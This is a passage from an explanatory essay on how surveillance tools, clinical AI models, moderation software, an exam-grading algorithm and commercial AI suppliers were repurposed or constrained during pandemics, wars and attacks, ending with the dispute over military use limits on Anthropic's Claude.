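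The city's disciplinary authorities soon announced that officials had wrongly given red codes to 1,317 depositors. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a picture of one of the city's venue codes that someone had sent them. Two officials, one of them a senior member of the city's epidemic command, had ordered the red codes without authority. The authorities removed the senior official from office, demoted the other and gave three subordinates lesser punishments.

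Officials in Zhengzhou changed the data itself, rather than reading it for a new purpose as in the other cases, and the change immediately restricted where people could go. A system of this kind therefore needs limits on who can change a person's status and a quick way to challenge a change, as well as rules on who may see the records. The punishments show that the central authorities found the episode embarrassing, but the punishments came only after a national outcry, when the depositors had already missed their protest.

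### Who can turn an identifier into a name?

TraceTogether and the system that Apple and Google introduced in May 2020 looked much alike to their users. In both, phones exchanged short codes by Bluetooth, a short-range radio signal, without needing to record where people were. The two systems differed in who could connect a code with a person.

TraceTogether was a central system:

1. A user registered a phone number, and later also an identity number. The server gave the user a permanent ID.
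2. The server encrypted this ID, with a key that only the authorities held, to make temporary identifiers that changed every 15 minutes or so.
3. Phones that came close to each other exchanged their current identifiers and stored them for 25 days.
4. A user who tested positive uploaded the stored list.
5. The server decrypted every identifier on it and gave contact tracers the phone numbers.

The records of most meetings therefore stayed on people's phones. But if police obtained someone's list, the authorities could use their key to find the names of everyone that person had been near.

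Apple and Google moved the secret from the server to the phone:

1. Each day the phone generated a random key, *K*, of 128 bits.
2. It derived a second key from *K* and used it to encrypt the number of the current ten-minute interval, *j*. In simplified form, identifier(*j*) = AES(HKDF(*K*), *j*), where HKDF is a standard way to derive one key from another and AES is a standard cipher. A day has 144 such intervals, so each daily key could produce 144 identifiers.
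3. The phone broadcast the current identifier and stored those it received from others for 14 days. Without *K*, nobody could tell that two identifiers came from the same phone.
4. A user who tested positive received a code from the health authority and could then choose to upload the daily keys for up to 14 days.
5. Every other phone downloaded these keys, recalculated the identifiers and compared them with its own stored list. If it found a long and close enough contact, it alerted its owner, and the server did not learn of the match.

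For each patient, a phone had to check at most 2,016 identifiers (14 × 144), which it could calculate from just 224 bytes of keys. The matching could therefore run on millions of phones instead of one server.

An official with full access to the server could learn very different things in each system:

| System | What the server could reveal |
|---|---|
| Shin Bet database | Where people's phones had been and which numbers they had contacted, for the whole population |
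| SafeWA | Who had checked in at which venue, and when |
| TraceTogether | Who had registered, and whom each infected user who uploaded a list had been near |
| Luca | How many people had checked in at a venue, but their names only with the keys of both the venue and a health office |
| Apple and Google | Random daily keys of infected users, with no names, places or contacts |

The last row assumes that the health authority kept no other records, such as the internet addresses from which people uploaded their keys. Even with those, an official would mostly learn who had tested positive, which the authority already knew. An outsider could learn somewhat more by placing Bluetooth receivers around a city. Once a patient's daily keys were public, the outsider could work out which of the recorded signals came from the same phone that day. But the receivers would have to be set up in advance, and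 police could not get the same information by writing to the health ministry.

The general principle, which data protection lawyers call data minimisation, is to collect and keep only what the purpose requires. In Singapore, Western Australia and Mainz, the barrier to reuse was a promise or a law, and officials could overlook it, reinterpret it or break it. With the Apple and Google design, police could not have obtained a list of contacts from the server, whatever their legal powers, because the list did not exist. Such a technical limit also has to be in place before the emergency. It could not have helped in Israel, where the Shin Bet had been collecting the records since long before the pandemic.

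### What the private design cost

Health officials wanted to know where people were catching the virus, as well as who should isolate. This information can help a government decide whether to close gyms or schools. Israeli interviewers tried to find out where each patient had been infected, and at their best succeeded in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. An app on the Apple and Google system could contribute almost nothing, because it did not record places and the authorities could not see who had infected whom. Officials could still ask patients, but that took thousands of interviewers.

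The design also gave two companies a say in public health policy. They allowed only public health authorities' apps to use the system and barred those apps from collecting location data. A government could build its own system, but Apple restricted how other apps could use Bluetooth while running in the background. In a trial on the Isle of Wight in 2020, Britain's first app, which was centralised, detected about 75 per cent of nearby Android phones but only 4 per cent of iPhones. The government abandoned it that June and adopted the companies' system. France asked Apple to relax the restriction for the French app, which was also centralised, but Apple refused.

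In April 2021 the companies also blocked an update to the app for England and Wales. It would have asked users who tested positive to upload the list of venues they had visited, so that the health service could find places where infection was spreading. Sharing the list would have been voluntary and would have served the app's original purpose, but Western Australian police had just obtained the same kind of data. No parliament had weighed the benefit to public health against the risk that the data would be used for other ends, and British voters could not remove the people who made the decision.

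There is little sign that privacy made the alerts less accurate. *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 app* (Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues, 2021) found that about 6 per cent of the people whom the app notified in England and Wales later developed symptoms and tested positive. It estimated that the app had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 cases in its first three months, depending on the method of calculation. The Shin Bet's figure was 3.5 to 4.6 per cent, or 7.3 per cent after the health ministry removed family members and duplicates. The two countries tested people differently and at different stages of the epidemic, so these figures do not show that the app was better. But they make it hard to argue that accurate digital tracing needed a central record of everyone's movements.

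The app's main weakness was that it worked only if both people had it. The Shin Bet could trace almost anyone with a phone, so a government that cares most about coverage may still prefer compulsory tracking. But it would have to accept many more mistaken quarantines and a central record that others will want to use.

### What was deleted and what survives

Most of the systems built for the pandemic have closed. Singapore shut down TraceTogether and SafeEntry in February 2023, after deleting the data that could identify people, except for records from a May 2020 murder case. Police are keeping those records indefinitely in case of further legal proceedings. In 2021, the government had disclosed no other use of the data in a criminal investigation.

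Australia closed COVIDSafe in August 2022 and deleted its data. Western Australia's 2021 law also covers other infectious diseases, so the improvisation left the state with a safeguard for the next epidemic. Luca stopped tracing contacts in 2022, and its owners turned it into an app for paying in restaurants. Visit records could legally be stored for only four weeks, but the company kept a well-known product that public money had helped to establish.

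The Chinese city of Wuxi announced in March 2023 that it had destroyed more than a billion pieces of personal data from the pandemic. It is unclear whether Zhengzhou did the same. Britain and Germany ended their apps' alerts in spring 2023. They had hardly any data to delete, since the daily keys were of no use after two weeks and the lists of contacts had never left people's phones.

The Shin Bet kept its pandemic data on separate servers and deleted it, at first after seven days and later after 14, though the comptroller found that it had broken its own rules four times. These safeguards covered only the tracing results. The database they came from is still in use, and the law behind it may soon become broader. A draft published in December 2023 would let the agency use spyware and, with approval from ministers and a parliamentary subcommittee, acquire powers over information that the law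 does not yet list. As of July 2026, a court challenge to the collection of the records was still pending, according to *Future Proofing Surveillance Law in Israel* (Cahane, 2026).

That same month the government decided to divert about 500 million shekels to the Shin Bet and the police to fight crime among Arab citizens of Israel, with part of the money going to the agency's intelligence technology. The Israel Democracy Institute's *The Shin Bet's Involvement in Combating Serious Crime in Israel* (2026) warns that this could greatly expand the use of the database, to cover people who merely know a suspect. The decision does not invoke section 7(b)(6), the clause that ministers used in the pandemic, and the agency had already taken on some criminal cases in recent years, so the decision does not follow directly from the pandemic tracking. But because the government did not invoke the clause,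 it has not asked for the parliamentary consent that the clause requires and that it obtained in March 2020.

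## AI systems used beyond what they were tested for

The Shin Bet's location errors probably mattered little when it was following a suspect across a city, but in the pandemic they put healthy people into quarantine. AI models are also prone to harmful errors when used for a new purpose, because their accuracy depends on the cases they learned from.

### What changes in an emergency

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is later applied to, which can make the model less accurate. For example, a hospital model might learn from old records that patients with certain blood pressures and oxygen levels tend to get worse. When a new disease arrives, the model still calculates its scores from those patterns, even though the patients may be older, the same oxygen level may point to a different danger, and far more patients may get worse.

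An emergency usually changes both the decision an AI system is used for and the harm an error can do. A score that nurses once used to decide whom to visit first may now help doctors decide who can move to a field hospital. An error that used to waste a few minutes can now kill someone.

How high a risk should be before doctors act on it depends on the harm that each kind of error does. Let *p* be the chance that a patient will deteriorate, *M* the harm of missing a case and *F* the harm of a false alarm. Doctors should act when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, or *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*). If a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, they should act on any risk above 10 per cent. If beds become so scarce that a false alarm does three times as much harm as before, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. An alert threshold chosen in normal times can therefore be wrong in a crisis,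 even if the model is just as accurate.

### One classifier, two populations

Suppose that a classifier, a model that sorts cases into groups, has a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent. It detects 90 per cent of the people who have a condition and correctly clears 95 per cent of those who do not. A doctor who sees a positive result wants to know something else, the chance that this person really has the condition. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it also depends on prevalence, the share of the group who have the condition:

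PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a classifier detects 90 per cent of people who have a condition and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who don't. In a group where 20 per cent have the condition, the share of flagged people who have it is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04), or about 82 per cent. If someone uses the same classifier on a group where only 1 per cent have it, the share falls to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent.

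Out of 10,000 people in the first group, the classifier finds 1,800 real cases and raises 400 false alarms. Out of 10,000 in the second, it finds 90 real cases and raises 495 false alarms. The classifier is no worse at recognising the condition in the second group, but that group has far fewer people with the condition and more healthy people who can be wrongly flagged.

The all-clear results change in the opposite direction. About 2.6 per cent of the people cleared in the first group have the condition, compared with 0.1 per cent in the second. So when a condition suddenly becomes common, as in an epidemic, an alarm is more likely to be correct and an all-clear is less likely to be. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they may also change in a real emergency.

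### Epic's Deterioration Index and COVID-19

The American company Epic Systems sells software that many hospitals use to keep patient records. The software includes the Deterioration Index, which scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, based on age, vital signs, nurses' assessments and blood tests. A high score means that the patient may soon need intensive care or resuscitation, or may die. Epic built the index on data from three healthcare organisations between 2012 and 2016, so the data included no COVID-19 patients.

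By April 2020 dozens of American hospitals were using Epic's Deterioration Index on COVID-19 patients. Doctors said they could not wait for a validation process that can take months or years, according to KFF Health News' *'Err On The Side Of Patient Care'* (2020). Epic encouraged this use, and its *Artificial Intelligence Triggers Fast, Lifesaving Care for COVID-19 Patients* (2020) quoted a doctor who said the index was "helping save lives". The following month the company reported that more than 50 health systems used the index and released an update to help them measure how well it worked for COVID-19.

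More than 100 hospitals eventually had it. Center for Health Journalism's *In scramble to respond to Covid-19, hospitals turned to models* describes a survey in which reporters contacted 80 hospitals. Of the 26 that replied, 12 had used machine learning or automated decision tools in their pandemic response. Because most didn't reply, the true proportion could be quite different.

The first independent test came from the University of Michigan. Its hospital had calculated the scores since late 2018 without using them in patient care, so doctors' reactions to the scores could not distort the results. *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model among Hospitalized Patients* (Singh, Valley and colleagues, 2021) examined 392 COVID-19 admissions between March and May 2020. In 103 of them the patient deteriorated, which the study defined as needing intensive care or a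 ventilator, or dying in hospital.

In random pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, the index had given the first a higher score 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. At a cut-off of 68.8, which intensive care doctors helped to choose, 74 per cent of the patients above the line deteriorated, typically about a day after the first warning. But the index caught only 39 per cent of the 103 patients who deteriorated, missing about 63, and no cut-off made it good at both avoiding false alarms and catching patients who would deteriorate.

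Singh and colleagues also tested using the index to choose patients for less intensive care. Of the patients it marked as low risk after two days, one in ten later deteriorated. The researchers advised against moving patients based on the score alone. They found no sign of bias by race or sex, though the sample was too small to rule it out.

*Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* describes a second evaluation, with 607 COVID-19 admissions. The index ranked pairs of patients correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the researchers' own rival model. Of the COVID-19 patients, 20.6 per cent deteriorated, against 4.2 per cent of other patients. This higher rate made the index's alerts look better than they would on an ordinary ward. If the index had the sensitivity and specificity that Singh and colleagues' figures imply, but only 4.2 per cent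 of patients deteriorated, about 26 per cent of its alerts would be right instead of 74 per cent.

On this evidence, the index ranked patients reasonably well, but the hospitals still took a risk by using it. Part of that risk predated the pandemic, because nobody had published an independent test of the index on any patients. Testing did not have to take years, since the Michigan researchers had preliminary results from 174 patients by late April 2020.

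### What hospitals do with the index now

The index remained in use after the emergency. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined seven studies covering 542,983 hospital stays. The pooled figure for ranking patients correctly was again 79 per cent, close to the 80 per cent that Epic reports. But results varied greatly between hospitals, and the figure was only 63 per cent in one study of 500 COVID-19 patients, so a hospital that had relied on Michigan's result could have been badly misled.

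Hospitals can run Epic's models as supplied or adjust them with their own data. Patel and colleagues recommend that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it. They found that outside researchers' results for Epic's sepsis model averaged 65 per cent, lower than the 76 to 83 per cent Epic reported.

Researchers have kept testing the index on other groups of patients. Byrd, Southwell and colleagues (2023), in *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults*, studied 13,737 patients and found that the index performed acceptably on individual scores but poorly over whole hospital stays. It also performed worse for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. *Development and Validation of the COVID-19 Hospitalized Patient Deterioration Index* describes a version that other researchers built specifically for COVID-19, partly because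 the original predicts no more than 38 hours ahead. In 2025 researchers tried the original on cancer patients already in intensive care. Those who died within 48 hours had an average score of 62.6, against 53.5 for those who survived, but the two groups' scores overlapped considerably.

### New models built in a hurry

Hospitals could instead have used models made for COVID-19. Researchers produced hundreds of them, but most were worse prepared than Epic's. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020) reviewed such models in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* and updated the review as more appeared. When it covered 145 models, they judged all 50 that predicted disease severity to be "poorly reported, highly biased, and overly optimistic", as quoted in *Predicting COVID-19 mortality with electronic medical records*.

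In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts and colleagues reviewed studies of models that read chest X-rays and CT scans. Of 2,212 studies published or posted between January and early October 2020, 415 remained after a first screening and 61 after a quality check. They concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. These were early models, and the conclusion does not apply to medical AI in 2026.

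One common fault was overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a small sample instead of a pattern that holds elsewhere. Singh and colleagues cite a model that ranked patients correctly 95 per cent of the time, but had been built and tested on 133 patients with 75 variables. Epic's index scored lower but was based on data from more than 130,000 hospital stays. In an emergency, an old tool with a known weakness may well be safer than a new one with an excellent score, provided somebody checks the old tool on the new patients.

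### YouTube without its reviewers

YouTube normally uses software to find videos that may break its rules, and human reviewers decide whether to remove them. In March 2020 the company let the reviewers stay at home and relied on software for some of their work. The videos were much the same as before, but a classifier that had been accurate enough to choose videos for human review could now remove them by itself. Videos it flagged by mistake, which a reviewer would have cleared in a minute, could now be taken down.

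YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company expected more mistakes. It could leave more harmful videos online or take down more harmless ones, and it chose to take down more. The figures changed sharply between the first quarter of 2020, when the new system was in place for only the last weeks, and the second:

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
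|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the appeal figures from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the success rates from Screen Rant. YouTube changed how it counted appeals that June, so the comparison between quarters may not be exact.

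Owners appealed against only about 3 per cent of the removals, and about half of those appeals succeeded. The reinstated videos amount to 1.4 per cent of all removals, up from 0.7 per cent. People whose videos broke no rule are presumably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all removals is probably lower than the rate for appeals, somewhere between 1.4 and 50 per cent. That range is too wide to be much use. YouTube could have narrowed it by having people check a random sample of removals, including those that nobody appealed. The figures also don't include the policy's benefit, which is the removal of harmful videos that would have stayed up under the alternative.

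In September 2020, YouTube began returning more of the review work to people. It now tells users that people review reported videos 24 hours a day. The reversal was only partial, and software continued to find most of the videos that YouTube removed, as it had before the pandemic.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams in England. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had advised holding them with students spaced apart or, failing that, delaying them. The education secretary instead told Ofqual to calculate grades and keep them broadly in line with previous years.

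Teachers' own estimates would have raised the share of A levels given the top grade, A*, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent. English universities base most of their offers on these exams. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how students would do on a good day. Some schools were also more generous than others, so using the estimates unchanged would have been unfair to students with stricter teachers.

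Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) sets out the method, which worked roughly as follows:

1. Teachers gave each student an estimated grade and a rank among the school's students in that subject.
2. The model took the grades that earlier students at the same school had achieved in the subject.
3. It adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in previous exams than their predecessors.
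4. It gave out the resulting set of grades in order of rank.

Teachers' estimated grades had no effect on results in large classes. If the model predicted two A grades for such a class, the student ranked third got a B, even if the teacher had estimated an A.

Teachers' grades counted in small groups of students, where past results are a poor guide. Ofqual calculated *n*, the harmonic mean of the number of students this year and the number in the earlier data. This kind of average stays close to the smaller number. If *n* was below 5, the teachers' grades stood. If it was above 15, the grades came from the model alone. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − *n*)/10, so they counted for half when *n* was 10.

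This made statistical sense, but teachers' grades were generous, and students in small classes benefited from that. About 70 per cent of schools had small groups in German, and the share of German students who got an A or better was 15.8 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In mathematics, where 9 per cent of schools had small groups, the difference was 0.4 points.

Ofqual already used these statistics in ordinary years to compare exam boards' national results with predictions based on students' earlier grades. A prediction can be accurate for a whole country and still be wrong for an individual student. In tests on 2019 data, the model was accurate to within one grade for more than 90 per cent of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place.

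### Who lost, and was the model unfair?

Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, mostly by one grade, and raised about 2 per cent. It had lowered about 25,000 by two grades or more.

Critics argued that the model favoured private schools. The share of A grades or better rose by 4.7 percentage points at these schools compared with 2019, but by only 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to have large classes and poorer students. The House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) records another complaint, that at grade C and above the model cut the results of students from poorer backgrounds by 10.42 per cent relative to their teachers' estimates, against 8.34 per cent for students from richer ones.

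Ofqual replied that teachers' unadjusted grades would have given private schools an even bigger advantage. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) supports part of this defence, since the gaps between social groups did not widen compared with earlier years. Both sides had correct figures but compared the results with different baselines. Still, the model could hardly give an excellent student at a school with a poor record a top grade if nobody there had recently achieved one. Ofqual knew of this problem, thought it affected about 0.2 per cent of students and left it to appeals.

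Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, better explained to the committee why people were angry. If 1,000 students each have an 80 per cent chance of an A, in a normal year about 200 of them will have a bad day in the exam and get a B. Without an exam, the model had to give 200 students a B, and each could reasonably say that they were an A student. Taylor told MPs that "the fundamental mistake was to believe that this would ever be acceptable".

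### Four days in August

Scotland had already faced similar protests over its own model. In response, the education secretary promised English students, against Ofqual's advice, that they could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual agreed rules for these appeals with the education department and published them at about 3 p.m. on Saturday 15 August. That evening the secretary phoned to say that the rules did not match government policy. Ofqual's board met at around 10 p.m. and took them down.

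By then the appeals looked likely to give 85 to 90 per cent of candidates their teachers' grades anyway, and to exclude a minority who had no suitable mock result. On Sunday evening Ofqual dropped the model. Taylor (2020), in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, announced on Monday that each student would receive the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, and apologised for the "real anguish" the grades had caused.

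The models in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland were also abandoned, although their designs differed. When exams were cancelled again in 2021, the education secretary promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms". The exam model became a precedent, but as an example of what to avoid. The Office for Statistics Regulation worried that public bodies would reject useful models too.

### Why did only one of them disappear?

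Accuracy does not explain it. Ofqual published its test results on the same day as the grades, and nobody discovered over the following weekend that the model was less accurate than it had claimed. The three cases differ more clearly in who could see the errors and what could replace the software:

| | Epic's index | YouTube's software | Exam model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people see an error? | Rarely: a missed patient looked like any other who got worse | Yes, if the owner noticed the removal | Yes, by comparing it with the teacher's grade |
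| Who lost? | Patients who mostly could not know it | Video owners, who could appeal one by one | Hundreds of thousands of students, on one morning |
| What could replace it? | Doctors' judgement, already in use alongside it | Human reviewers, once they could return | Teachers' grades, already collected |
| What happened? | It became routine | Partial reversal | Withdrawal within days |

The pattern fits, but three cases are not enough to separate the causes, because the exam model had visible errors, identifiable losers and a ready alternative together. Israel's phone tracking also had all three, with interviewers as the alternative, yet it ran for almost a year. One difference is that the tracking sent people into quarantine a few at a time, while the students all learned their grades at the same time, just as universities were filling their places.

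The replacement for the exam model was also unusually easy to accept because no student's grade went down. The burden fell on universities with too many students and on later applicants, who had to compete with holders of generous grades. YouTube had no equally easy replacement, since restoring human review meant bringing people back to work. Doctors could ignore a score from Epic's index if they distrusted it, so there was hardly anything to withdraw, and no one had to decide to end its use. The index is therefore less dangerous than a system that acts alone, but no one has to justify keeping it.

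### General-purpose chatbots in a crisis

General-purpose language models are now entering emergency work. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that people often write disaster warnings badly, and that chatbots could help officials write them if the public takes the results seriously. Published evaluations of such a model in a real disaster are still hard to find.

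There is more evidence about personal crises, in which people turn to general-purpose chatbots, often with no official or doctor involved. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes research which found that chatbots are good at recognising distress but frequently fail to refer users to sources of help. A developer who tested only whether the model detected distress would have passed it. The failure is also as hard to see as a patient missed by Epic's index, because a user who never receives a helpline number may not know that the chatbot should have offered one.

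## When the supplier decides: companies in war and after attacks

Epic encouraged hospitals to use its index on COVID-19 patients, but the hospitals made the decision. A supplier can play a much larger part in how its product is used in an emergency. It may offer the product before anyone asks, limit where it works, or withdraw it during a war. The robot makers signed their pledge in calm conditions, but Clearview, SpaceX, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all had to make such choices during a conflict or just after an attack.

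### Clearview's free offer to Ukraine

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face recognition system from billions of photographs that it copied from websites and social media without asking the people in them. Its main customers were American police forces. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the company's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, wrote to the Ukrainian government offering the system for free. Reuters reported that Ukraine's defence ministry began using it on 12 March. Clearview said it held more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network, so it could identify many Russian soldiers.

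Ton-That suggested using the system to identify the dead, reunite refugees with their families and check people at roadblocks. Ukrainian volunteers used it to find the relatives of dead Russian soldiers and send them photographs of the bodies. Time magazine reported that by late 2023 more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had access to the system and had used it to identify more than 230,000 people.

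The offer was free, so Ukraine did not have to go through a purchase, which is often when someone asks how well a product works. A wrong match at a roadblock could get an innocent person arrested or shot, and injuries can make a dead person's face hard to recognise. Without a public count of errors, the number of identifications is little evidence of accuracy. Clearview gained a wartime success it could show other customers, in the same month that Italy's privacy regulator fined it €20 million over its database.

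### Starlink near the front line

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, reached Ukraine even faster. On 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began, the minister Mykhailo Fedorov used Twitter to ask SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, for help. Musk replied within hours that the service was active. SpaceX had designed it mainly for civilian customers, but Ukrainian soldiers were soon using it to direct artillery and fly drones.

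SpaceX then tried to limit the military use it had made possible. In September 2022 Ukraine wanted coverage around Crimea so that sea drones carrying explosives could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused, and later said agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones through Starlink. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut the service in parts of southern Ukraine during a 2022 counter-offensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

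If that report is right, the second decision was much more dangerous than the first. Soldiers know before they set out that they can't rely on coverage a supplier has refused to extend, but cutting existing coverage can leave them without communications in the middle of an attack.

Military use of Starlink continued despite the limits. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract to pay for Starlink in Ukraine, which made the service depend less on Musk's goodwill, though the terms stayed secret. In February 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine block terminals that Russian forces had obtained, so by then the company was managing access to a battlefield network with one side's government.

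### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud service. The project had begun before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Sources in the unit told the reporters that during the war that followed, officers used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

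Microsoft had announced in May that an earlier review had found no evidence of anyone using its technology to harm people in Gaza. It now opened a second review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for the unit, because Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Smith said the investigators had examined Microsoft's own business records, not the customer's data. This restriction protects customers' privacy, but it also explains how a supplier can miss a use that breaks its terms until a journalist reports it.

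The Guardian called this the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the war began. It also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first article. Microsoft therefore stopped supporting the surveillance but probably didn't end it. Unwinding it would have required deleting the recordings, which Microsoft could not do once it no longer held them.

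### When should a chatbot company call the police?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of conversations about violence. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

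Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI after the Wall Street Journal revealed this. Before the end of the month, the company had promised to report more cases, including some in which the user had not mentioned a target, method or time. It also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police and said it would have reported the account under the new rules.

OpenAI had been looking for dangerous conversations to enforce its usage policy. Under the new rules, the same monitoring supplied information to the police more regularly. The company was able to make this change in about two weeks because it didn't need a new law. The change is understandable, but attackers are very rare. Suppose that one user in a million is planning an attack, and that reviewers report 90 per cent of these users and one in 10,000 of everyone else. Fewer than one in 100 reports would then concern a real attacker. Whether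 the rules are worthwhile depends on what the police do next, since a visit from a trained officer harms an innocent person much less than an armed raid.

### The contract for Claude

Anthropic could neither cut off a user, as SpaceX could, nor read a suspicious conversation, as OpenAI could, with the version of its language model, Claude, that the US military used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

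The terms for military users were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Both prohibitions existed only in the contract. Once Claude was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see what users asked, alter the model or shut it down.

In autumn 2025 the Department of War told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained by email that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that mistakes could be grave. The company also feared that Claude, if used for surveillance, would collect more about Americans than the user intended,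 and argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's AI contracts.

### A question about the Maduro raid

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude reportedly played some part in the operation through Palantir, which supplies software to the military. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee asked Palantir about Claude's role, and that a Palantir executive took the question as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied that it had expressed concern.

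Both sides nevertheless accepted that the use was allowed. A Pentagon memorandum described it as "clearly permitted" by the terms, and Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection. The public does not know what Claude did. If it only analysed intelligence, the terms expressly covered that use, and the raid would be a poor example of emergency repurposing.

The raid mattered to the dispute because of the employee's question. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. But a supplier that cannot see how customers use its product can only find out whether they are keeping to the contract by asking. According to the California judgment, the government's record did not show whether the question concerned Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else.

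### Calling the company during a missile attack

A hypothetical question in early December 2025 had already damaged relations. Michael asked Amodei whether Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them. People familiar with the administration told Albergotti that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. In a court declaration in March, Michael gave a similar account of a meeting on 4 December. He said Anthropic's leaders had wanted the department to call "in real time" for permission to depart from one of the restrictions.

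Anthropic called the accusation "patently false". It said every version of the contract language it proposed would have allowed missile defence, and sources familiar with its view said it had offered a specific exemption. At a meeting with Hegseth on 24 February, Amodei repeated that the military could use Claude to automate missile defence.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts what Amodei said in December. He could have suggested calling the company, and a written exemption could still have followed, though Anthropic denies that he made the suggestion. The written proposals matter more, because officers responding to an attack would have to follow the contract, not someone's memory of a meeting.

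An exception granted by telephone would be a bad arrangement, whoever proposed it. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. If officers need 5 minutes to confirm the attack and must launch an interceptor 10 minutes before impact, they have 15 minutes to find an executive with the authority to answer, prove who they are, and describe a secret military situation to someone who might not be allowed to hear it. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in 10 to 15 minutes, which would leave no time for a call. The attack might also have cut the telephone lines.

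The call would add almost nothing to the decision either. Nobody at Anthropic could check the radar data, and an executive would almost certainly agree to the request. Since the restriction was only contractual, an unanswered call would not have disabled Claude. Officers could have used it anyway and left the legal dispute for later. The danger is that someone obeys the contract and hesitates. An exemption written in advance avoids this and gives both sides time to test how well Claude does the task.

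### What "all lawful uses" would permit

A Pentagon official told Albergotti, "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." That is a sound objection to the telephone call, but the clause the Pentagon wanted went much further than the missile problem required. An exemption for missile defence would let the military use Claude against incoming missiles while still barring it from letting Claude choose people to kill on its own. "All lawful uses" would permit both wherever the law allowed them, in peacetime as well as during an attack.

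A contract that forbids only unlawful uses adds no restrictions beyond those already in law. The law leaves a good deal open on both autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. Agencies have bought records of Americans' movements from commercial data brokers without a warrant, and a language model could combine such records far faster than analysts can.

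The government's lawyers are also the first to decide what is lawful, and their interpretation can stay secret for years, as it did with the NSA's collection of phone records. The Pentagon may have been sincere when it assured Anthropic that it would use the models only for legal purposes, but a supplier that could not see into the system could not have known if officials later changed their interpretation of the law.

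### Who should set the limits?

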